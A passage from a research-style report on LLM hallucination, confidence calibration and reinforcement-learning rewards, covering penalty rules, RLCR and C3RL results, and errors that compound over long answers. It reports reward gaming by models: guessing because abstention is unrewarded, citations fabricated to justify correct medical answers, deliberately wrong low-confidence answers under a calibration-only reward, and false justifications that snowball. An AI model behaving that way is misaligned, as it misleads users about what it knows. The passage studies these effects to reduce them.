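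A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If an error costs $L$ points, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)L,$$

which is positive only if $p > L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence threshold $t$, the penalty therefore has to be

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

Confidence thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 require penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points, respectively, for wrong answers. The table gives the expected score for answering under each rule. Abstaining always scores 0, so a model should answer only when the expected score is positive.

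| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

An examiner can create the same incentive by giving one point for a correct answer, $t$ points for an abstention and nothing for a wrong answer. If an abstention earns 0.75 points, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right.

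### Why more training strengthens the habit

A common reinforcement learning algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each question several times. It then makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times, abstaining six times, guessing correctly once and guessing wrongly once.

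| | Average reward | Right guess, relative to average | Wrong guess, relative to average | Each abstention, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| Penalty of 3 | −0.25 | +1.25 | −2.75 | +0.25 |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, every abstention scores below the average, so training makes abstaining less likely. The two guesses together score above the average, so guessing becomes more common. A penalty of 3 for a wrong answer reverses this, because a guess must then be right more than 75% of the time to score better than abstaining, and these guesses are right only half the time. Without the penalty, more training moves the model closer to always guessing, and extra compute only speeds this up.

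Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found a similar trend in models' confidence. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. During training, its average confidence on the 2024 AIME competition problems rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98. Accuracy also improved, but not enough to justify the increase in confidence. A version of the expected calibration error (ECE) that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

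This reward does not discourage a model from the extreme confidence of putting all its probability on a single response. But it doesn't require such confidence, because a model that divides its probability among several correct responses earns just as much. Their proof that the reward leads a model to a single response therefore does not quite succeed.

### Calibration before and after post-training

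The best-known example is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which plots the model's confidence against its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training. The expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it.

In June 2026, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense repeated the comparison in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, using six open models and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They measured the probability that the models gave to each of the four options.

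| Model family | Smaller base model | Smaller assistant | Larger base model | Larger assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) | 0.066 | 0.167 | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion) | 0.043 | 0.242 | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion) | 0.062 | 0.421 | 0.103 | 0.245 |

Post-training made all six models more accurate but less well calibrated. The larger assistants were better calibrated than the smaller ones, but in each family the larger assistant was still worse calibrated than the smaller base model, which took far less compute to train.

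Post-training raised the ECE by an average of 13.1 points without the chat format, in which the model receives a user's message and replies as an assistant. Using the format added another 2.7 points.

The researchers then showed each model an answer, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be correct. Depending on how the researchers asked, the models were on average 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own. Moving the model's answer into the user's message reduced the overconfidence without retraining.

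These results trace much of the problem to post-training, but they can't show which stage is responsible. Earlier research cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the models standing in for human raters often favour confident responses, whether or not they are correct. That preference would also produce overconfidence, separately from any reward for correct answers.

### Guessing in OpenAI's reasoning models

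Reinforcement learning for reasoning evidently does not always make a model guess more. When OpenAI introduced its SimpleQA test in 2024, its reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini left more questions unanswered than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did. The company suggested that the o1 models could use their reasoning to recognise what they did not know.

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini guessed more than their predecessor, o1. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, o3 had a hallucination rate of 33% and o4-mini 48%, compared with 16% for o1. Yet o3 was also more accurate than o1, at 59% compared with 47%. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both correct and false. A reward for correct answers would produce this pattern, and o3 had far more reinforcement learning than o1. But OpenAI has not published the rewards it used, so other changes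 may be responsible.

OpenAI's comparison of o4-mini with a small GPT-5 model on SimpleQA, described earlier, shows how accuracy scores can favour the model that guesses. In 2026, Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison and added a second condition, in which they told the models in the prompt that only correct answers would earn credit and asked them to make their best guess.

| | Correct | Wrong | Not answered |
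|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, ordinary prompt | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, ordinary prompt | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

With the ordinary prompt, the older o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but GPT-5-mini is more accurate when both have to guess. GPT-5-mini therefore seems able to answer slightly more questions correctly, and its lower accuracy with the ordinary prompt came from leaving questions unanswered.

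The model also abstained mostly on questions it would have answered incorrectly. Telling it to guess turned abstentions into answers on about 62% of all questions, but raised its accuracy by only 5.8 percentage points. Roughly one in eleven of those extra answers was correct, compared with more than two in five of the answers it gave by choice. A developer who chose between this model and o4-mini by ordinary accuracy would have picked o4-mini and lost the ability to withhold answers that were likely to be wrong.

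### Correct answers with fabricated support

A reward for correct answers can also encourage errors elsewhere in a response. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained models to answer medical exam questions by searching clinical guidelines, research abstracts and a medical database. Each model had to give an answer and a short summary of the evidence, with a citation for every claim. The researchers first fine-tuned the models on examples of good searches, then used reinforcement learning to reward either correct answers alone or correct answers with supported claims.

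| | Accuracy, 7B | Fabrication, 7B | Accuracy, 14B | Fabrication, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 69.6% | 16.5% | 73.5% | 15.2% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 74.6% | 31.8% | 77.8% | 30.5% |
| Reward for correct, supported answers | 75.1% | 4.7% | 78.4% | 4.3% |

Here 7B and 14B stand for 7 and 14 billion parameters. "Fabrication" is the share of claims that GPT-5.5 judged to be uncited or unsupported by the cited source. Such claims may still be true, so these are not error rates. Rewarding correct answers alone roughly doubled fabrication at both sizes, and doubling model size hardly reduced it.

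In one example, the model correctly recommended the drug empagliflozin for a patient with diabetes and heart disease. To justify this, it wrote that the drug had cut major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The trial actually found a 14% reduction in those events and a 38% reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The model had not looked up the trial, but it earned the full reward because its recommendation was correct.

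To test whether the models were using their sources, the researchers replaced the search results with irrelevant text. The 7B model trained only for correct answers lost 5 points of accuracy, while the one trained for supported answers lost 17. The first model had learned to answer mainly from memory and add citations that looked appropriate.

The second reward gives credit for a correct answer only if every claim passes an automated check against its own citation. It also adds smaller rewards for well-supported claims, relevant searches and keeping the number of searches low. Removing the citation requirement but keeping a bonus for supported claims raised fabrication in the 7B model from 4.7% to 12.8%. Doubling the bonus led to hedging and lowered accuracy by about a point.

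### A reward for honest confidence

Comparisons between companies' models can't isolate the effect of the reward, because too much else differs. A more decisive test is to train the same model twice with different rewards. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this with a method called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Its reward is

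$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the *Brier score*, a standard measure of how good a probability forecast was. A correct answer given with full confidence earns 1 point, a wrong answer given with full confidence loses 1, and a wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0.

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out as

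$$p^2 - (q - p)^2.$$

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier term alone, an answer with a 70% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 70% has an expected reward of −0.21, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. Replacing the Brier score with another proper scoring rule doesn't always work. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% has an expected reward of $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$, which is again lower than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

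The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and another on mathematics. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed from a third of the HotpotQA questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested each model on the kind of task it had trained on and on several others.

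| | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy on other tasks | ECE on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | | |
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| **Mathematics** | | | | |
| Base model | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
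| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR removed nearly all of the calibration error on HotpotQA and more than half of it in mathematics, while lowering accuracy by less than one point. The ordinary reward also reduced calibration error on the tasks used for training, but only because accuracy had risen to match the model's high confidence. On HotpotQA, the resulting confidence scores were no better than chance for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. On other tasks, the ordinary reward made calibration worse.

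Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from the analysis of their own uncertainty that RLCR models write before stating their confidence. When Damani and colleagues prompted the ordinarily trained HotpotQA model to write such an analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they left the analysis out of the RLCR model's answers, its ECE was still low, at 0.09.

### From penalties to confidence in a small model

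In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tried the penalty rule directly. They gave the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B a different threshold $t$ with each mathematics problem, stated the matching penalty in the prompt and scored the answer accordingly. But the model abstained too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty, and it behaved much the same whatever the threshold.

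They then had the model state a confidence $p$ with every answer and calculated what it would have earned at each threshold if it had answered only when $p$ was at least $t$. They rescaled the scores so that a correct answer earned 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention $2t - 1$, which leaves the best choice at each threshold unchanged. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

$$R = 2pc - p^2,$$

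where $c$ is again 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the RLCR reward in another form. Rewarding honest confidence therefore amounts to penalising errors at every possible level of risk at once, and in these experiments it was much easier to learn from.

Wu and colleagues tested the model on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very difficult mathematics problems, and on SimpleQA, although the model had been trained only on mathematics. They measured calibration error with a smoothed version of the ECE.

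| | Accuracy, BeyondAIME | Calibration error, BeyondAIME | Accuracy, SimpleQA | Calibration error, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29.1% | 0.632 | 6.2% | 0.821 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 36.1% | 0.560 | – | – |
| Reward for honest confidence | 39.5% | 0.177 | 5.8% | 0.459 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.431 | 54.5% | 0.451 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.160 | 43.8% | 0.098 |

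On the mathematics problems, the small model came close to GPT-5's calibration and was far better calibrated than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although both of those models were much more accurate. Its confidence also separated right from wrong answers better than GPT-5's did. Training with the reward did not reduce its accuracy on these problems.

The model's calibration on SimpleQA was on a par with Gemini 2.5 Pro's but clearly worse than Grok 4's, although the paper's abstract describes it as on a par with both. Grok 4's calibration error was 0.307, and GPT-5's was lower still. The new reward roughly halved the model's overconfidence on trivia, but a great deal remained. The model was right about 6% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.459, so its stated confidence must have averaged roughly 50%.

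### What calibration costs in accuracy

A third method, C3RL, uses a simpler calibration reward and adds information about how hard each question is. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling with Confidence*, first had the untrained model answer each training question ten times. During training, the model gives an answer with a confidence from 1 to 10 and receives

$$R = R_{\text{correctness}} + R_{\text{calibration}} + R_{\text{reference}}.$$

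The first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The second is $+\beta$ if the model is right with a confidence above 5 or wrong with a confidence of 5 or less, and $-\beta$ otherwise. The third is $+\alpha$ if the model solves a question that the untrained model always got wrong, and $-\alpha$ if it fails one that the untrained model always got right. The constants $\beta$ and $\alpha$ set the weights of the second and third terms.

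The team compared C3RL with several other methods on two models. The table gives the main results, averaged over three text benchmarks:

| | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ECE, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Accuracy, Llama 3.2 3B | ECE, Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.9% | 0.337 | 43.9% | 0.276 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 65.3% | 0.300 | 48.9% | 0.380 |
| Reward for calibration only | 56.6% | 0.117 | 23.3% | 0.081 |
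| RLCR | 64.4% | 0.163 | 46.7% | 0.112 |
| C3RL | 64.5% | 0.107 | 50.1% | 0.159 |

Rewarding calibration alone gave Llama the best calibration in the table but nearly halved its accuracy. This confirms the earlier calculation, as expected if the model had learned to give wrong answers with low confidence. Compared with the ordinary reward, C3RL lowered Qwen's accuracy by 0.8 points and raised Llama's by 1.2. But RLCR calibrated Llama better than C3RL did, so neither method is best for both models.

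C3RL's calibration term also has a theoretical weakness. It gives a correct answer the same reward at a confidence of 6 as at 10, so it does not train a model to distinguish between those levels. Yang and colleagues nevertheless found that C3RL produced more finely graded confidence than RLCR, which tended to push their models towards the extremes.

Ma and colleagues found a larger drawback on Qwen3-8B, where RLCR improved calibration but noticeably reduced accuracy in mathematics. They argue that the two goals conflict in an overconfident model, because changes that make it more accurate also tend to make it more confident. Their derivation holds fixed the accuracy that confidence should match, although rising accuracy would itself narrow the gap between the two.

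The proposed remedy is to reward the two parts of the response separately, so that correctness affects only how the model learns to reason and calibration affects only how it learns to state its confidence. This matched the accuracy of the ordinary reward and beat RLCR's by 4.3% on average over five mathematics benchmarks. The model's ECE fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128. If this result holds up, the loss of accuracy comes from mixing the two signals, and models can be calibrated without it.

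*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that some reward schemes based on error penalties push models towards overconfidence and others towards underconfidence. The model's behaviour before reinforcement learning also matters. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a model that nearly always states the same high confidence rarely states a lower one, so reinforcement learning has little chance to reward it for doing so. The paper proposes first fine-tuning the model to use a wider range of confidence levels.

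### Tests that state the penalty

Kalai and colleagues argue that the main public tests discourage developers from using a better reward, even if one is available. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives a little, but its instructions could still lead a grader to score an abstention below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Tests do not directly cause hallucinations, as OpenAI accepts, but they influence which models and training methods developers choose, and a method that makes a model abstain more will usually lower its headline score.

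Separate tests for hallucination already exist, but they have little influence compared with the hundreds of tests that reward guessing. The researchers therefore propose stating the penalty for errors in every question on the main tests, an approach they call an *open rubric*. For example, a prompt might state that a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. Varying the penalty allows the same questions to test a model at several levels of risk.

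To see how this would affect a developer's decision, the researchers tried a simple safeguard on four leading models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The table gives average scores per question with and without this safeguard.

| | Accuracy, ordinary prompt | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
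| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's ordinary accuracy but raised every model's score when errors were penalized. Stating the penalty also raised all four models' scores without the safeguard, so the models could adjust to the stakes to some extent when they knew them. They still adjusted too little at penalties of 3 and 9, where all four scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better by abstaining from every question.

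### Objections to rewarding abstention

Users may not want a model that abstains. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions with the ordinary prompt, and someone who asked many such questions might well prefer a rival that always answered. None of these experiments measured how users would react. Companies that compete for users have an incentive to find out, and they may find that users prefer a model that guesses. One possible compromise is for the model to answer and state its confidence. But as Kalai and colleagues point out, some users disregard low-confidence warnings, and it may be better to withhold the answer from them.

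The right penalty also depends on the situation. A wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, but a wrong figure for a lift's capacity could be dangerous. Users rarely say how much risk they will accept, so a model that does well on tests that state the penalty may still misjudge the stakes in ordinary conversation. The researchers acknowledge that tests without stated penalties are more realistic in this respect.

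A model may also learn to abstain too much, as the small Qwen model did when Wu's team trained it on stated penalties for errors. Developers can detect this by including a test with no penalty for errors and checking that accuracy does not fall. Such an accuracy test remains useful as long as it is not the only test.

The most serious technical objection is that calibration learned on one task may not carry over to others. RLCR's calibration error was 0.03 on HotpotQA but averaged 0.21 on other tasks, and the models sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other. A version first trained to imitate written examples of uncertainty was better calibrated on other tasks, with an error of 0.18 after training on mathematics, but its accuracy on those tasks fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%. Wu's team also tested estimating confidence with a second network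 that predicts the reward during training. This method had the lowest calibration error on BeyondAIME, at 0.061, but its error on SimpleQA was 0.665, much worse than that of the model trained to state its confidence.

Training on more varied tasks might help, but these studies do not show how varied the tasks would need to be. Still, it is encouraging that a model trained only on mathematics became less overconfident about trivia, because it must have learned something about its own reliability that applied beyond mathematics.

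### An algorithm that succeeds at the wrong task

The argument that persistent overconfidence points to an inadequate algorithm is strongest when reinforcement learning rewards only correct answers. Enough training would eventually have removed the errors of the multiplication program described earlier. But no amount of training compute would teach a model to abstain when it should under this reward, because the best policy is to guess whenever a guess has some chance of being correct.

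The problem, however, is the reward. In experiments by Damani's team, adding one term to the reward cut the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03, with the same network, training questions and basic learning algorithm. This counts against the view that fixing overconfidence requires a new architecture, at least for the kinds of questions a model has trained on. It also counts against waiting for more scale. OpenAI argues that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy, because a small model that knows no Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori. The 4-billion-parameter model's results on mathematics support this.

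All the models in these training experiments had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest developers rarely disclose the rewards they use. Some leading models had low guessing rates in late 2026, which suggests that the approach can work at full scale but doesn't show which rewards produced those rates.

A better reward for confidence also does little to reduce errors. After its training, the small Qwen model still gave wrong answers to about 94% of SimpleQA questions when it had to answer them all. The training had lowered its confidence in those answers but had not taught it new facts.

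## Errors that accumulate in long answers and long reasoning

A model's score on short questions poorly predicts its performance on long tasks. Models now write reports, programs and proofs that take hundreds or thousands of steps, and even a small chance of error at each step can make at least one error almost certain.

Suppose each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and a single failure spoils the result. The chance of completing $n$ steps is then $p^n$, which falls to half after $\ln 0.5 / \ln p$ steps.

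| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps until success falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

The same arithmetic applies to confidence. Suppose a model writes reports with 100 independent claims each, is 99% confident in every claim, and gets 99% of them right. It is perfectly calibrated on single claims. But if it presented every report as free of errors, it would be badly overconfident, because only 37% of the reports would be.

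### LeCun's argument that errors must diverge

Yann LeCun uses this calculation to argue that language models are "doomed" because they are *autoregressive*: they write one token at a time, each based on the ones before. In posts reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he defines $e$ as the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. He writes that training can reduce $e$ but cannot eliminate the problem, so solving it would require models that are not autoregressive. He repeated the claim at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

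If LeCun is right, no amount of training would be enough for very long answers. But his formula gives implausible results at error rates that sound low. Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens with an error rate of 1% per token, and about every 700 with 0.1%. Reasoning models often write many thousands of tokens before reaching a correct answer, so either their error rate per token is tiny or the formula doesn't describe them.

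According to Miranda, the formula assumes that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that a model can never recover from an error. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann LeCun*).

Recovery makes the largest difference. Suppose a language model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and, once wrong, a 10% chance at each further step of getting back on track. As the answer gets longer, its chance of being on track levels off at $0.10/(0.01 + 0.10) = 91\%$. Without recovery, its chance of still being on track after 1,000 steps would be only 0.004%. Miranda proposes fitting error models with and without recovery to success rates at different lengths, but reports no results yet.

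Recovering from an error helps more in some tasks than in others. A model that corrects a slip in a calculation can still give the right answer. In a biography, a false date remains an error even if every later sentence is true, unless the model goes back and changes it.

Errors that are not independent can also leave more answers free of mistakes. If 100-step answers average one error each and the errors are independent, 37% of the answers contain none. If the same number of errors all fall in one answer out of twenty, 95% contain none and the rest have 20 errors each.

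The argument would also apply to people. If slips were permanent, a mathematician who made one every hundred lines could hardly ever finish a long proof. People do produce long proofs, because they reread their work and correct it. A nonzero error rate per step therefore doesn't show that a method is inadequate for long tasks.

### What small gains per step are worth

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a much more hopeful conclusion from the same calculation. They solve it for the longest task that a model can complete with a success rate of $s$:

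$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a test score on short questions but lets a model complete tasks ten times as long. Progress on short questions can therefore seem to have nearly stopped while the length of task a model can complete is still growing fast.

Doubling the feasible length of a task still takes as much compute as halving the error rate per step, because halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. By the accuracy law from Apple's experiments, described earlier, halving the errors takes about 7 times as much pretraining compute for school mathematics and 330 times as much for short factual questions. If a long task consisted of steps like these, the same increases would double its feasible length.

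To test models directly on long tasks, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of many five-letter words. At every turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when answering without written reasoning, even the best of these models, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of being error-free by turn 15.

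Written reasoning helped when the model received many words at once. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not add more than six numbers, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first, could add more than 100. With a success rate of at least 80%, Gemini 2.5 Pro could complete tasks of 120 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 432 steps and GPT-5 2,176 steps. If the formula applies here, GPT-5 was right on 99.990% of steps and Gemini on 99.814%, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points let GPT-5 complete tasks 18 times as long.

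These results also count against one of LeCun's predictions. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a language model spends a fixed amount of computation on each token, and that systems that could plan an answer before giving it would be "extremely different" from autoregressive models. Reasoning models do much of this planning by writing more tokens, and they are still autoregressive. But the task is artificial, and an ordinary program would do it without error. Success on it is necessary for reliable work on long tasks but far from sufficient.

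### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Step accuracy in these experiments fell as the task went on, partly because models tend to build on their own mistakes.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration of this problem by testing ChatGPT and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, such as whether a number is prime. Both models answered yes or no in the first word more than 95% of the time, before working through any of the steps. When that answer was wrong, they followed it with a false justification. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. When asked separately whether 13 divides 9677, it answered no.

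ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false claims in a separate conversation, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The correct reply to the deciding question was always "no", so a general tendency to say no could explain part of these results. Even so, many of the errors came from answering first and then staying consistent with the answer, rather than from missing knowledge.

Telling the models to think step by step greatly reduced the errors. Both then answered every question about US senators correctly, and were wrong on at most 10% of the questions about prime numbers and 30% of those about flight connections. But when GPT-4 still got an answer wrong, its reasoning contained a snowballed error about 95% of the time.

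Sinha and colleagues tested the effect more directly by rewriting a model's earlier answers in the running-total task. The more wrong answers they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Accuracy also dropped somewhat when all the earlier answers were correct, which suggests the length of the text matters too. Larger models mostly overcame the length problem, but not the effect of mistakes in their earlier answers. The researchers think this is because pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to contain more.

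Reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not have this weakness. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Or they may have worked out each turn afresh, since they did not refer back to their earlier answers. Removing the history also helped models that do not reason, which supports the second explanation.

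### How larger models do over a long answer

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) argues that this problem gets worse as models get larger. He had open models write long factual answers, then used Claude with web search to check whether each claim had support. The table shows the results for the Qwen3 family on LongFact++, a set of questions on many topics. The values in the last column are products of his figures and are approximate, because he estimated the starting rate and the rise separately.

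| Parameters | Supported claims overall | Unsupported at the start | Relative rise by the end | Unsupported at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 37.1% | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.7% | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% |
| 4 billion | 59.3% | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% |
| 8 billion | 65.0% | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% |
| 14 billion | 68.7% | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% |
| 32 billion | 75.2% | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% |

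Larger models start their answers with a lower rate of unsupported claims, but that rate rises by a larger proportion over the answer. Chakrabarti concludes from this that larger models are less reliable, but the table doesn't support that. The largest model's rate at the end of its answers was lower than the smallest model's rate at the start. For every model from 1.7 billion parameters up, the rate rose by about 15 to 23 percentage points, with no clear trend by size. The relative rise was greater for larger models mainly because they started from a lower rate. A rate that starts at 63% can rise by at most 59% of its starting value, because it cannot exceed 100%.

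On two other tests, the 32-billion model had a slightly lower share of supported claims than the 14-billion one, so size does not always help. The rise in errors towards the end of a biography may also have a cause other than snowballing, since biographies often begin with well-known facts and move on to obscure ones, which models are more likely to get wrong.

Chakrabarti offers a more detailed explanation based on comparing each model with a stronger one, the *oracle*. For each possible next token $x$, he measures their disagreement as

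$$\delta(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_O(x),$$

where $p_M$ is the model's probability and $p_O$ the oracle's. Averaged over the tokens the model might choose, the squared disagreement splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \underbrace{(\mathbb{E}[\delta])^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}[\delta]}_{\text{risk}}.$$

*Bias* is the average disagreement, and *risk* is how much the disagreement varies between tokens. Suppose the weaker model gives one date a probability of 90% and another 10%, while the oracle gives them 99% and 1%. The squared bias is 0.02 and the risk is 0.52. The two models mostly agree, but one time in ten the weaker model will write the date that the oracle gives only a 1% probability, and its later sentences then have to fit that date.

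If the oracle had also given 90% and 10%, both parts would be zero, although the weaker model's probabilities would be the same. The weaker model therefore cannot calculate its risk or bias from its own probabilities, because both are defined by comparing two models. It could still have a useful internal signal of doubt, like the one found earlier in Gemma.

Between 1.7 billion and 14 billion parameters, risk and bias both shrank, but risk grew from 31% to 49% of the total because bias shrank faster. When a model made its first unsupported claim, its uncertainty about the next token jumped and then halved within one token, while its disagreement with the oracle took three to five tokens to halve. *Semantic entropy*, which measures how much the meaning varies when a model answers repeatedly, was also about 30% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim. A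 model can therefore appear more certain when it is building on a mistake.

To test for cause and effect, Chakrabarti altered the probabilities of candidate tokens wherever the two models disagreed strongly. He reduced the risk while holding the average disagreement fixed, then let the model continue. Across six models from three families, the best setting for each removed 35% to 74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer. This is good evidence that individual unlucky token choices cause later errors. But the method needs a stronger model at every step, so it also draws on that model's knowledge, and developers could not use it to improve their best model.

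The work has a single author, the models have at most 32 billion parameters, and all of them answered without extended reasoning. No person spot-checked Claude's judgements about the claims. The results provide little evidence about how snowballing affects the reasoning models that most needed testing.

### Whether longer reasoning repairs errors

More reasoning gives a model more chances both to make mistakes and to detect them. In HalluHard's long conversations, more reasoning helped some models but not others.

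In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which longer reasoning makes models less accurate. In one, the model reads about an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statements about probabilities, and must say how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85% to 90% as its reasoning grew longer. Its written reasoning repeatedly returned to the irrelevant numbers.

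On questions with five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its reasoning grew longer. This happened only when researchers let the model choose how long to reason, sampled five answers to each question and sorted them by length. In that comparison, a model may write more because it is already confused. R1 showed no such decline when the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves.

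Another task asked models to predict students' grades. Longer reasoning led some of them to rely less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Showing the models a few solved examples largely corrected this. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned. Gema and colleagues therefore showed that extra reasoning can introduce errors, but not that it usually does.

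A model's confidence might also rise as it reasons, whether or not its answer improves. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that a model can settle on a wrong idea early and then become more confident in it with every sentence it writes that agrees with that idea. They gave 47 trick questions to Llama 3.1 8B and varied how much they told it to reason.

| Amount of reasoning | Accuracy | Average confidence minus accuracy | Reported ECE |
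|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 49 points | 0.044 |
| Heavy | 74% | 25 points | 0.015 |

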